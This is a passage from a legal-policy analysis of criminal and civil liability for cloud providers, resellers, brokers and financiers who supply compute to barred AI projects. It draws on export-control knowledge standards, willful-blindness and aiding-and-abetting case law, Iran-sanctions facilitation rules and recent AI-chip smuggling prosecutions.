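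The choice of civil standard matters most for suppliers that were careful but unlucky. The table shows what would happen to the cloud company under each rule if its compute reached a barred project.

| What the cloud company did or knew | Civil fine without fault | Civil fine with "reason to know" | Willful crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked the reseller carefully and found nothing | Liable | Not liable | Not guilty |
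| Ignored a public website naming the project as the reseller's main client | Liable | Liable | Not guilty |
| Knew about the project but honestly thought the rental was legal | Liable | Liable | Not guilty |
| Knew about the project and knew the rental was illegal | Liable | Liable | Guilty |

"Reason to know" seems the better civil standard for sales through resellers and shell companies. Under it, a supplier that avoids looking is still liable for what a reasonable check would have revealed. Liability without fault is easier to justify when a company rents a large cluster directly to a customer whose exact name is on the official list, since screening a name takes seconds. Even then, a threshold like the one in the November 2026 rule would spare suppliers ruinous fines over trivial amounts of compute.

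Requiring willfulness for the criminal tier would make convictions harder to obtain than under the draft offenses, which require only knowledge of the facts. The extra protection makes most sense in a new law's first years, when a sales manager could easily misunderstand it. The requirement would do little to hinder prosecution in the cases that matter most, because officials who find a forbidden training run in progress can tell the supplier in writing that continuing is a crime.

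## When does a provider with thousands of customers know enough to be guilty?

The draft offenses depend on what a supplier knew, and "reason to know" fines depend on what it should have noticed. Both are hard to establish for a cloud company, which may have thousands of customers and normally sees their accounts, payments and usage but not their code.

Suppose a cloud company has 5,000 customers, and one of them is a front for a barred AI project. The company's screening software catches the front but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other customers. That leaves about 101 flagged accounts, each with roughly a 1 percent chance of being the front. Even if an official warned the company that one of its customers was a front, the company would not know which account to close.

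### What "knowledge" means under the export rules

Under the EAR, a company knows a fact if it is certain of it or has "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Export Law Blog quotes the full definition, which adds that officials can infer this awareness from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of facts. An exporter that strongly suspects the truth therefore cannot use the lack of confirmation as a defense.

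The EAR's definition of knowledge gives no percentage for a "high probability". BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not" and adding a "reasonable person" standard, but the EAR still use the older wording. U.S. Treasury's *§ 850.216* (2024), which covers American investment in sensitive foreign technology, goes further and defines knowledge to include "reason to know". In a criminal statute, that wording would let prosecutors convict a careless company of a "knowing" crime.

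A 1 percent chance that a flagged account is the front meets none of these tests. But the company can learn more by asking questions, and the export rules give it reasons to ask.

### Which warning signs must a supplier resolve?

Under general guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an exporter that sees no warning signs can usually rely on what its customer tells it. If it does see warning signs, it should ask about them, and if the answers do not settle its concerns, it should drop the sale or take the matter to BIS. BIS also forbids exporters to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff not to let customers mention the final user.

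BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 warning signs for sales of AI chips. Most concern customers who take delivery of hardware, including data centers and cloud providers. A compute law would need similar signs for customers who only use the chips remotely. The table below lists some of BIS's signs on the left and suggests equivalents for rentals on the right.

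| Warning sign in a chip sale | Possible equivalent in a rental |
|---|---|
| A data center cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling or space to run the chips | A reseller orders far more capacity than its known customers could use |
| A cloud provider cannot confirm that its users do not have headquarters in China | A reseller will not say where its customer has its headquarters |
| The buyer received no advanced chips before the October 2022 controls | The customer opened its account just after the government barred a project |
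| The buyer gives only a home address for a large order | One person's payment card covers a 2,000-chip account |
| The buyer shares an address with a party on a government list | Logins come from a listed project's internet addresses |

BIS also recommends that chip sellers check when a customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. It advises sellers to get a written statement from the data center that it can run the servers and that the end user may operate there. BIS considers site visits or independent audits good practice, and recommends extra scrutiny of data centers that can run at least 10 megawatts of AI servers. At an assumed 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, that is about 7,700 H100s. The 2,000 chips in the invented example would draw 2.6 megawatts. The November 2026 licensing threshold of about 759 H100s is about 1 megawatt,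 so a supplier that looked closely only at sites of 10 megawatts or more would miss many rentals above that threshold.

A warning sign can show that a customer is hiding something without showing what. A new company with no website might be a front for a barred project, but it might also be a startup that wants to keep its product secret. Ignoring such a sign is careless, but it amounts to knowledge only if the signs together make it highly probable that the particular fact that would make supplying the customer illegal is true.

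The government can make some of these facts easier to prove by publishing them. In May 2025, BIS announced that certain Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend line, were probably made in violation of the EAR. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes this as conferring BIS's knowledge on industry. Officials could do the same for compute by publishing the names of a barred project's shell companies and resellers.

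### When is a supplier willfully blind?

In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the leading case on willful blindness, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, Pentalpha, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied almost everything except its appearance. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any American patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer did not find SEB's patent. SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe that patent, and had to prove that Pentalpha knew about it.

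The Supreme Court held that willful blindness can take the place of knowledge if the defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning of it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough. Pentalpha met both requirements, largely because it had withheld information from the lawyer. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that willful blindness is not knowledge and that the majority had not justified treating it as such.

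*Global-Tech* was a civil patent case, but the majority borrowed the doctrine of willful blindness from criminal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the majority's test could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

The government can meet the EAR's definition of knowledge more easily than the *Global-Tech* test for willful blindness. Under the EAR, a cloud company has knowledge if it is aware of a high probability that its customer is a front, even if it did nothing to avoid the truth. Under *Global-Tech*, prosecutors must also show that the company took a deliberate step to avoid the truth, such as ordering an employee to stop investigating. This requirement protects a company that has not yet reached the front's account in a backlog of 101 flagged accounts. It also creates a risk that a company will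 let the backlog grow on purpose. A fine for missing a review deadline could address that risk without proof of willful blindness.

### How does a company know something?

The evidence about one customer may be spread across a company. In the invented example, a salesperson might know that the reseller refuses to name its customer, a network engineer that all 2,000 chips are working on one job, and a security analyst that someone has logged in from the barred project's office. If each has only one of these facts, nobody at the company knows who the customer is.

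The EAR do not settle when a company knows something. Export Law Blog, discussing charges against Amplifier Research, points out that neither the regulations' definition of knowledge nor their list of violations addresses the question. BIS's general guidance warns that officials can attribute one employee's knowledge to the firm. That covers a salesperson who knows all the relevant facts, but it leaves open whether prosecutors can combine the facts if three employees each know only some of them.

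Courts have disagreed about whether a company knows everything its employees collectively know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller checks at once, and the bank did not report it. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. The First Circuit approved, reasoning that a company should not escape liability by dividing up its work. But in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil fraud case, the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar instruction because it might let a jury find a guilty mind by combining facts that several employees held innocently.

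The D.C. Circuit's approach seems safer for a crime with long prison terms, especially because large cloud companies have tens of thousands of employees. But it rewards a company for keeping its departments from sharing information. A compute statute could require large providers to collect the warning signs for each big account in one file and have a named employee review it. If that employee read the file, prosecutors would not need to combine what different employees knew. If nobody read it, the company would have broken the review duty, whether or not it was guilty of knowingly supplying compute.

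A billing database may show that a customer has passed the legal limit weeks before any employee looks at the record. Treating everything in a company's databases as its knowledge would come close to strict liability, because cloud providers record far more than their employees can read. An alert that reaches an employee is better evidence of knowledge, and switching off an alert after it began flagging a profitable customer may be evidence of managers' willful blindness.

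Receiving a warning may not prove that a company knew its contents. BIS charged a company named Unisol with knowingly selling cameras in violation of the rules after another company had notified it of the problem. GW Thompson Law questions whether Unisol acted knowingly, because the charging letter did not address whether anyone there had read the notification. A cloud company could face the same dispute over an unread report in its abuse inbox. A government notice should therefore go to a designated contact who has to acknowledge it.

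### Is ordinary service a form of aiding?

If Congress banned a project but did not make supplying it a crime, prosecutors could still try to charge a cloud company with aiding and abetting the people who ran it. Three recent Supreme Court decisions suggest that this would be difficult. All three were civil cases, and none interpreted the material-support crimes.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 attack in which a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a law that allows damages from anyone who aids an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family said the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and that their algorithms had recommended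 its posts.

The Court unanimously ruled for the companies. It accepted that they knew they were playing some role in ISIS's enterprise, but the family also had to show that the companies had knowingly and substantially helped with the Reina attack. The companies had treated ISIS like their other users, and their algorithms matched all kinds of posts with interested users. The family did not allege that the gunman had planned the attack on the platforms. Their main complaint was that the companies had failed to remove ISIS. The Court found no duty to do so, and added that even if there had been one, inaction so far removed from the attack would not have counted as aiding it.

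The Court also indicated that, in deciding whether a supplier is liable, strong evidence of knowledge can make up for weaker evidence of help, and vice versa. Special treatment or encouragement would count against a supplier, and someone who helps a criminal enterprise systematically enough can be liable for everything it does. The Court's example was *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a burglar's partner kept his accounts and handled the sale of stolen goods for years. She was held liable for a murder he committed during a burglary, though she was not there. Frost Brown Todd's *Supreme Court defines limits of social media company liability* adds that the Court left room for liability when a company provides a routine service in an unusual way.

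A cloud company that rents 2,000 chips for $10 million has a closer relationship with its customer than Twitter has with someone who opens a free account. It negotiates a contract, and its engineers may help set up the cluster. If the company also knew about the forbidden training run, its help would be tied to one crime instead of a whole organization's activities.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) suggests that selling to a known lawbreaker may not be enough to make a supplier guilty. Mexico sued seven American gun makers, alleging that they aided dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers for Mexican drug cartels. A federal statute blocks most suits over the criminal use of guns, so Mexico relied on an exception for companies that knowingly break gun laws. The Court therefore applied the criminal law of aiding and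 abetting, and unanimously rejected the suit.

Justice Elena Kagan explained that the gun makers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and that Mexico had not identified the dealers or shown that the makers knew who they were. Mexico had plausibly alleged only that the makers knew some dealers broke the law and could have done more to stop them, which Kagan described as indifference. Even if the makers had knowingly supplied the guilty dealers, she thought it "far from clear" that this alone could count as aiding, because they sold to everyone on equivalent terms.

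Kagan contrasted the gun makers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that the Court had found guilty in 1943 of conspiring with a small-town doctor. An average physician needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Direct Sales sold this doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times the morphine an average physician needed. It gave him special discounts, used high-pressure sales methods and continued after the Bureau of Narcotics had warned that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier. A cloud company would resemble Direct Sales if it offered a barred project a discount to expand its cluster after an official warning, but would look more like a gun maker if it accepted the order through its website at the standard price.

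The third decision, *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, involved better evidence about individual customers. Cox, an internet provider, had received more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who illegally downloaded music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*. A Cox manager who handled piracy had told his team to "F the DMCA", the copyright law that encourages internet providers to cut off repeat offenders. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

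On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed the remaining finding against Cox. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the provider must have intended the infringement, which can be proved only by showing that it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing that a particular subscriber will infringe is not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had ruled out other theories, including aiding and abetting, without a good explanation.

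If courts applied *Cox* to compute, a cloud company could know which customer was the barred project and still avoid liability, because AI chips have many lawful uses. But the decision depended partly on the Copyright Act, which does not specify when one person is liable for another's infringement. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that Congress ordinarily imposes such liability expressly. Congress could do so for compute by making knowing supply a crime in itself, as § 2339B already does for terrorist groups. The supplier would then be guilty of its own crime, and prosecutors would not have to prove that it wanted the training run to succeed.

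### Binance's messages and Tornado Cash's software

Two cryptocurrency prosecutions show how much proving a provider's knowledge depends on internal evidence. Binance, then the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, pleaded guilty in November 2023 to violating IEEPA and to two other charges, and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. It admitted causing at least $898 million in trades between American users and users in Iran. Its software matched buyers and sellers automatically, so no employee had chosen those trades.

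The messages showed that managers understood the problem. In 2018, Binance's chief compliance officer reminded its founder, Changpeng Zhao, that the exchange had users from sanctioned countries and asked whether it would block their internet addresses. Another compliance employee joked about a banner inviting people to launder drug money there. Binance also had data on where its users were, so it could have identified and blocked the Iranian accounts. The company with 101 flagged accounts has no comparable list of accounts to block. Zhao pleaded guilty only to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering program. A judge sentenced him to four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

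Roman Storm helped create Tornado Cash, a service that mixed many users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders could not easily trace it. Prosecutors said the service had laundered more than $1 billion, including money stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organization under US sanctions. Storm argued that he had written software that ran without him and that he did not control how people used it. According to the indictment, after the Treasury added one of Lazarus's cryptocurrency addresses to its sanctions list in 2022, the founders added a sanctions check to the website but agreed in private messages that the check would not work.

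In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Prosecutors had argued that he knew the business was moving criminal money. But the jurors deadlocked on the charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate IEEPA, according to Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business* (2025). The deadlock did not acquit him, and prosecutors asked to retry him on both charges.

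Storm's lawyers then told the judge that *Cox* supported him. Prosecutors called the ruling "inapposite" and said Storm's conduct did not resemble Cox's, according to The Block's *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges*. In August 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla moved the retrial to April 26, 2027, because she had not yet ruled on his motion for acquittal, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

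The jury gave no reasons for its deadlock, so the case does not establish that a privacy service is safe from sanctions law. But Binance kept customer accounts and ran the exchange itself, while Storm could plausibly say that the software worked without him. A cloud company is closer to Binance because it bills its customers and can cut them off at any time.

### Is refusing to inspect workloads a form of blindness?

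Some cloud providers offer "confidential computing", which encrypts data even while a chip is processing it, so the provider cannot see the workload. A prosecutor might argue that a company that sells this service has arranged not to learn about illegal training.

That argument is weak if the company offers the same privacy to everyone. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to keep data from their cloud provider, and a policy that existed before the suspicious customer arrived was not a deliberate step to avoid learning about that customer. *Smith & Wesson* also helps the provider. Mexico complained that the gun makers had not made their serial numbers impossible for criminals to remove, but the Court held that a manufacturer does not become an accomplice by omitting a feature the law does not require. Inspection might not reveal much anyway, since training code rarely shows who owns the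 model.

The case against a provider is stronger if it changes its practice for one customer, for example by moving a flagged account to encrypted machines after a warning, deleting the account's billing records or telling sales staff not to ask who is behind the account. Advertising can also count against a provider. In *Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held a file-sharing company liable because it had encouraged users to infringe copyright, partly by marketing its software to users of Napster, a similar service. A provider that advertised chips to developers "whose projects governments won't allow" would be open to a similar claim.

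A compute statute could establish that declining to inspect workloads is not, by itself, evidence of knowledge or willful blindness. In return, it could require providers to keep the records they already collect about identity, billing and chip use. Lawful customers would keep their privacy, and investigators could still use the records to calculate the largest training run an account could have completed.

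### The cloud company under three sets of facts

In the invented example, the barred project has its headquarters in Shanghai and is on the official list in the draft offense, and the rental has not yet begun.

In the version with no warning signs, the reseller has been in business for years. It names a drug-research company as its customer and supplies convincing but forged ownership records. The cloud company checks the records and finds nothing wrong. The size of the order is not suspicious in itself, because drug researchers also rent large clusters.

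In the case of ignored warning signs, the reseller is three months old, has no website and refuses to name its customer. During a two-day trial before the contract begins, two engineers listed on the project's public website log in under their own names. An analyst reports all this to her manager and asks for permission to contact the reseller. The manager reads the report, tells her to drop the matter and approves the rental at the standard price. The logins are the most important evidence, because without them the manager would have known only that the reseller was hiding its customer's identity.

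In the third version, the sales director messages a colleague before the rental begins: "It's the Shanghai project. Keep their name out of the file." She then gives the reseller a discount.

| Legal test | No warning signs | Ignored warning signs | Explicit message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge under the EAR | No | Probably | Yes |
| Willful blindness under *Global-Tech* | No | Yes, if the manager believed the project was probably the customer | Not needed, since she knew |
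| Aiding the project's own crime | No | Unlikely: ordinary service on standard terms | Possible: she hid the customer and gave a discount |
| Draft designation-based offense | Not guilty | Guilty if prosecutors prove blindness | Guilty |

The director's message would also help prove willfulness, since people rarely keep a customer's name out of their own files if they think the sale is legal. Her knowledge would count as the company's because she was doing her job and trying to win business for the company. If a junior engineer wrote "I bet this is that Shanghai lab," his message would prove much less. He might be guessing from the size of the order, and unless he told someone responsible for the account, the company could argue that his suspicion shouldn't be attributed to it.

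## When are brokers and resellers liable for someone else's supply?

A barred AI project may depend on people who never own or operate a chip. In the invented example, suppose an American agent supplies no compute but introduces the shell company to the Singapore reseller for a 2 percent commission, or $200,000, on the $10 million rental. Prosecutors could charge her with aiding a crime only if someone committed one, and a foreign reseller may have broken no American law. Sanctions and export rules address this problem in several ways.

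### Facilitation under the Iran sanctions

OFAC's Iran regulations forbid Americans to help with some transactions that are legal for the foreign company carrying them out. Under § 560.208 of the *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (eCFR, 2012), a US person may not "approve, finance, facilitate, or guarantee" a foreign person's transaction if the regulations would forbid a US person to carry it out. A Singapore company may be free to sell Singapore-made pumps to Iran, but an American who arranges the sale violates the ban. "US person" covers American citizens and companies wherever they are, and anyone in the United States.

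The table pairs acts that the Iran regulations forbid with equivalents for a barred AI project.

| Forbidden act | Equivalent for compute |
|---|---|
| Approving a foreign person's transaction | A manager in Seattle signs off on a foreign subsidiary's rental to the project |
| Lending to a foreign firm specifically so it can make goods for Iran | An American bank lends a reseller $5 million to rent chips for the project |
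| Guaranteeing a foreign person's transaction | An American investor promises to pay the data center if the reseller cannot |
| Referring an order that the US person could not accept | An American cloud company turns the project away but forwards its order to a foreign competitor |
| Changing procedures so that a foreign affiliate can act alone | An American parent stops reviewing large rentals so that its affiliate can accept the project |

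The regulations treat the loan as an illegal export of services in its own right. Section 560.416 also bars Americans from brokering goods or services for Iran "from whatever source", so the ban applies even if nothing else in the deal is American.

The last two acts in the table come from § 560.417. An American company may not drop an approval requirement so that a foreign affiliate can take a specific Iranian contract, or change an affiliate's procedures for the specific purpose of making forbidden business easier. *OFAC IRAN ITSR 31 CFR 560.417*, a commentary on the section, notes that the wording suggests the change alone is a violation, even if no transaction follows. OFAC uses the same language in its North Korea regulations, reproduced in FindLaw's *Facilitation; change of policies and procedures; referral of business opportunities offshore*. Congress could adapt this language for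 barred AI projects.

Section 560.208 does not mention knowledge. OFAC can therefore fine an American who facilitated a sale without knowing that it was for Iran, although a criminal conviction still requires willfulness.

### Schlumberger's managers in Texas

The oil-services company Schlumberger worked in Iran and Sudan through foreign subsidiaries, which US sanctions generally allowed at the time. But its drilling and measurements business was headquartered in Sugar Land, Texas. Between 2004 and 2010, managers based in the United States approved equipment spending for the two countries, made business decisions about the work there and helped fix broken tools. Staff also disguised some of the spending requests.

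In March 2015, Schlumberger Oilfield Holdings, a Schlumberger subsidiary, agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate IEEPA. It agreed to pay $232.7 million (a $155.1 million fine and $77.6 million in forfeiture) and to serve three years of corporate probation. The company had policies meant to keep US-based staff out of this business, but it had not trained those staff adequately.

A cloud company's foreign subsidiary may depend on its American headquarters in much the same way. Staff at headquarters might decide which data centers receive new chips, approve large contracts and repair clusters that fail. Under a facilitation ban, the company could not let any of them work on a barred project's account. A large training run needs frequent technical support, so the ban might stop the rental even if American law did not apply to the subsidiary.

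Congress took a more direct approach to Iran in 2012, when it generally barred foreign companies that Americans own or control from dealing with the country. Facilitation still matters when an American helps an independent foreign company, as the agent does in the invented example.

### Causing a supplier to break the law

Facilitation covers Americans who help foreigners. IEEPA also covers anyone, including a foreigner, who causes someone else's violation. Congress added the language on causing violations in October 2007.

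CSE TransTel, a subsidiary of the Singapore technology company CSE Global, had contracts to install telecommunications equipment for energy projects in Iran. Between June 2012 and March 2013, it paid some of its suppliers through 104 US dollar transfers, worth about $11.1 million in total, from an account at a Singapore bank. The transfers passed through the American financial system. OFAC, the US sanctions office, concluded that TransTel had caused at least six financial institutions to export financial services from the United States to Iran. In July 2017, the two companies agreed to pay $12,027,066 to settle the case.

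The companies had made the case easier to prove by promising the Singapore bank in writing, in April 2012, that they would not send Iran-related transactions through it. A cloud company could ask resellers for a similar promise not to pass chips on to a barred project. If the Singapore reseller signed it and then served the project anyway, the promise would be good evidence that the reseller had deceived the cloud company into supplying the project.

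But a causing rule may not work if the main offense requires knowledge. OFAC can hold banks civilly liable without fault, so TransTel's payments caused violations even if the banks knew nothing about Iran. The draft offenses described earlier require knowledge, so a deceived cloud company would commit no crime, and the reseller could argue that it caused no violation. A general federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), largely defeats that argument in criminal cases. It punishes anyone who willfully causes another person to do an act that would be a crime if the person causing it did it directly. Congress would need to write an equivalent rule for civil fines.

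### Helping with an export violation

The export rules list more ways to take part in someone else's violation. BIS forbids anyone to "cause or aid, abet, counsel, command, induce, procure, permit, or approve" an act that the EAR prohibit. It separately forbids soliciting or attempting a violation, or conspiring to commit one.

BIS can use these provisions against a manager as well as an outside broker. Visual Compliance's *In the Matters of Trilogy International Associates, Inc* (2018) describes a case in which BIS charged a company with exporting controlled items to Russia three times without a license, and charged its president, William Michael Johnson, with causing or aiding the same exports.

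Under another paragraph, § 764.2(e), no one may buy, sell, store, use, finance, transport or service an item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. Unlike the facilitation ban, this paragraph requires knowledge. It could apply to a landlord who houses smuggled chips or an engineer who repairs them, even if neither was involved in the smuggling.

These provisions have the same gaps as the rules they support. For example, § 744.24 does not cover the London project with no Chinese parent, so an agent who arranged that project's rental cannot have aided a violation of that section. Under a facilitation rule, her liability would depend on whether she could lawfully have supplied the project herself.

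The limits on "support" by US persons, discussed earlier with BIS's 2025 guidance on weapons and military intelligence, can apply even if no one else commits a violation. BIS defines support to include moving items between foreign countries, or facilitating their movement, even when the EAR do not otherwise cover the items. An American broker could need a license to arrange a sale of Chinese-made chips from Malaysia to a foreign missile program. The limits also cover contracts and services, so they could apply to lending and negotiating.

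BIS expanded these limits in 2021 under the Export Control Reform Act, which directs the president to control Americans' activities connected with weapons and foreign military intelligence. BIS has also told Americans they need a license for some work involving advanced chip factories in China, and the version in eCFR also covers facilitating shipments. Congress could do the same for compute by adding forbidden training runs to the list of activities that Americans may not support. The knowledge requirement would protect a broker who had no idea what the customer was training.

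### The Supermicro case and other chip brokers

Most prosecutions over AI chips have charged conspiracy or smuggling rather than facilitation. The largest case involves servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Taiwan office manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, and outside broker Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun.

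According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, three men arranged for a Southeast Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The company claimed to be the end user but allegedly passed servers on to customers in China without the required license. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Prosecutors say the defendants deceived the manufacturer's compliance staff and government inspectors about where the servers were.

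Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists the four counts as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Chang has not appeared in court.

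Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1 (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena. The company's response could produce documents that help the defense (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026). Sun's plea does not establish that Liaw took part.

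Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. In August, the company announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that its current senior managers knew about the alleged scheme. The company had also disciplined or dismissed some staff for breaking its policies. But Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, notes that it gave few details. An internal inquiry in 2024, when the alleged scheme was already under way, reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company knew of any diversion or tried to get around export controls.

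The case shows why a compute law needs to cover brokers. Sun could be guilty of conspiracy without owning the servers, because the crime is agreeing with others to break the law. If the allegations are true, he also knew far more about the real customers than the manufacturer's compliance staff did. An offense that covered only companies selling or renting out chips could miss the people against whom the evidence of knowledge is strongest.

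In a second case, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California reseller called EarthMade Computer, in October 2026. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send GPU servers to China. He is charged with conspiracy, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months. Money-laundering charges could matter for financiers and payment processors, since they handle a scheme's money.

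In one alleged deal, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, the $510 million in the Supermicro case would buy about 1,800 servers. If each held eight H100s, the roughly 14,500 chips could within days pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. A few brokers can therefore matter as much to a ban as a large cloud company.

Prosecutors can bring charges before a shipment arrives. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes a case against three men who allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company to send to China through Thailand. In Florida, prosecutors charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia chips, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Taiwanese prosecutors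 also charged nine people in August 2026, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, over server exports to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026).

### Which compute intermediaries would these rules cover?

The table shows how two of the rules would apply to intermediaries in the invented example if all of them were American and knew that the barred project was the real customer. The first column of answers assumes that Congress has copied the Iran sanctions for barred projects. The second assumes that someone transferred the chips in Malaysia without a license that the EAR required.

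| Intermediary | Iran-style sanctions | EAR § 764.2(e) |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller of the capacity | Yes, as a supplier in its own right | Probably, if selling access counts as using or selling the chips |
| Agent who refers the shell company to a foreign reseller | Yes, as a broker | Unclear, though she may have aided the transfer |
| Bank that lends money for this rental | Yes | Yes, if the loan finances the chips |
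| Colocation landlord that houses the chips | Yes, because space and power are services | Yes, because it stores the chips |
| Payment processor that handles the invoices | Yes | Unclear, because moving a payment may not count as financing |

Section 764.2(e) would cover none of the five parties if they did not know who the customer was. Under the Iran-style rules, OFAC could still fine the bank for financing the foreign reseller's deal. The limits on support by US persons could cover all five if they knew the model was for a weapons program, but not if it was only a very large commercial model.

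### When does a facilitation offense become too broad?

Almost any business service makes someone else's transaction easier. The reseller may need an accountant, an insurer, an email provider and a lawyer, and each may have its own suppliers. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court required knowing and substantial help for a company to be liable for aiding an attack. The word "facilitate" isn't limited to help that is knowing or substantial, and § 560.417 only gives examples of what the word covers.

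OFAC's since-repealed Sudan regulations drew a clearer line. They did not treat purely clerical work or reporting as facilitation if it did not further the trade. An American parent could record its subsidiary's Sudanese sales in its accounts but could not finance or insure them. A compute law could make the same distinction, because an accountant who adds the reseller's $10 million to a spreadsheet does not help the project train a model, while a lender may make the rental possible.

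The rule on referrals could also restrict speech. Forwarding the project's order to a foreign reseller is a business service, but publishing a price comparison of 50 cloud companies is not, even if the project reads it. In the rule on changing procedures, Congress should keep the requirement of a specific contract or purpose. This requirement protects a parent company that gives its foreign managers more freedom for ordinary business reasons, even if one of them later accepts a barred customer.

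Payment processors are the hardest intermediaries to fit into the offense. A processor may handle millions of payments a day and see only the two parties' names and the amount. Fining it without fault for processing one $1 million invoice would give it a reason to drop small AI companies. In the CSE Global case, OFAC settled with the company that had sent the payments, and the sender seems the better target for a compute law too.

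A narrower offense could read:

> It is a crime to arrange, approve, finance or guarantee a specific supply of AI computing above the threshold, or to refer a customer's order to another supplier of such computing, knowing that the computing will go to a listed project or be used for a forbidden training run. This applies whether or not the supplier commits a crime.

The agent who earned $200,000 would be guilty if she knew who was behind the shell company, even if the reseller had broken no law. A bank would be guilty if it knowingly financed this rental, but not if it had given the reseller a general credit line before the project appeared. The landlord would fall under the main offense instead because it supplies space and power. The payment processor would not be guilty, but officials could order it to stop payments to or from a named account and punish it if it knowingly disobeyed.

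## Can these laws reach providers in other countries?

In the invented example, the data center is in Malaysia and the reseller is in Singapore. Congress could write a statute that applied to both companies, but American police can't arrest anyone in Singapore or shut down the data center in Malaysia. A foreign supplier's risk of penalties depends on its links to the United States and on whether its own government will help.

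### Five links to the United States

American sanctions and export-control laws reach foreign conduct through five main links to the United States: nationality, conduct on American territory, the use of dollars, American goods, and foreign goods made with American technology.

US sanctions apply to Americans wherever they live. Virgil Griffith, who advised North Korea on cryptocurrency, was living in Singapore when the Department of Justice charged him as a US citizen. Agents arrested him at Los Angeles airport. An American who managed the Singapore reseller would face the same risk, even if all her colleagues were Singaporean.

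A foreign company can also act on American territory from abroad. The German software company SAP came under US sanctions law by exporting software and services from the United States to people in Iran. A foreign cloud company that ran customers' jobs on servers in Virginia would have a similar link to the United States. The link would be much weaker if the chips were in Malaysia and only a login request passed through an American server.

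American goods remain subject to restrictions after they leave the United States. In *Hajavi*, the Eleventh Circuit quotes a rule that forbids reexporting American goods to Iran from a third country.

An H100 made in Taiwan might never enter the United States, but the foreign direct product rule allows BIS to control it anyway. The rule has existed since 1959 and now has several versions, which generally depend on three things:

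- Technology: the product comes directly from specified American technology or software, or from a factory whose essential equipment does.
- Product: most versions cover only listed items, such as chips above certain performance limits.
- Destination: the product is going to a specified country or customer.

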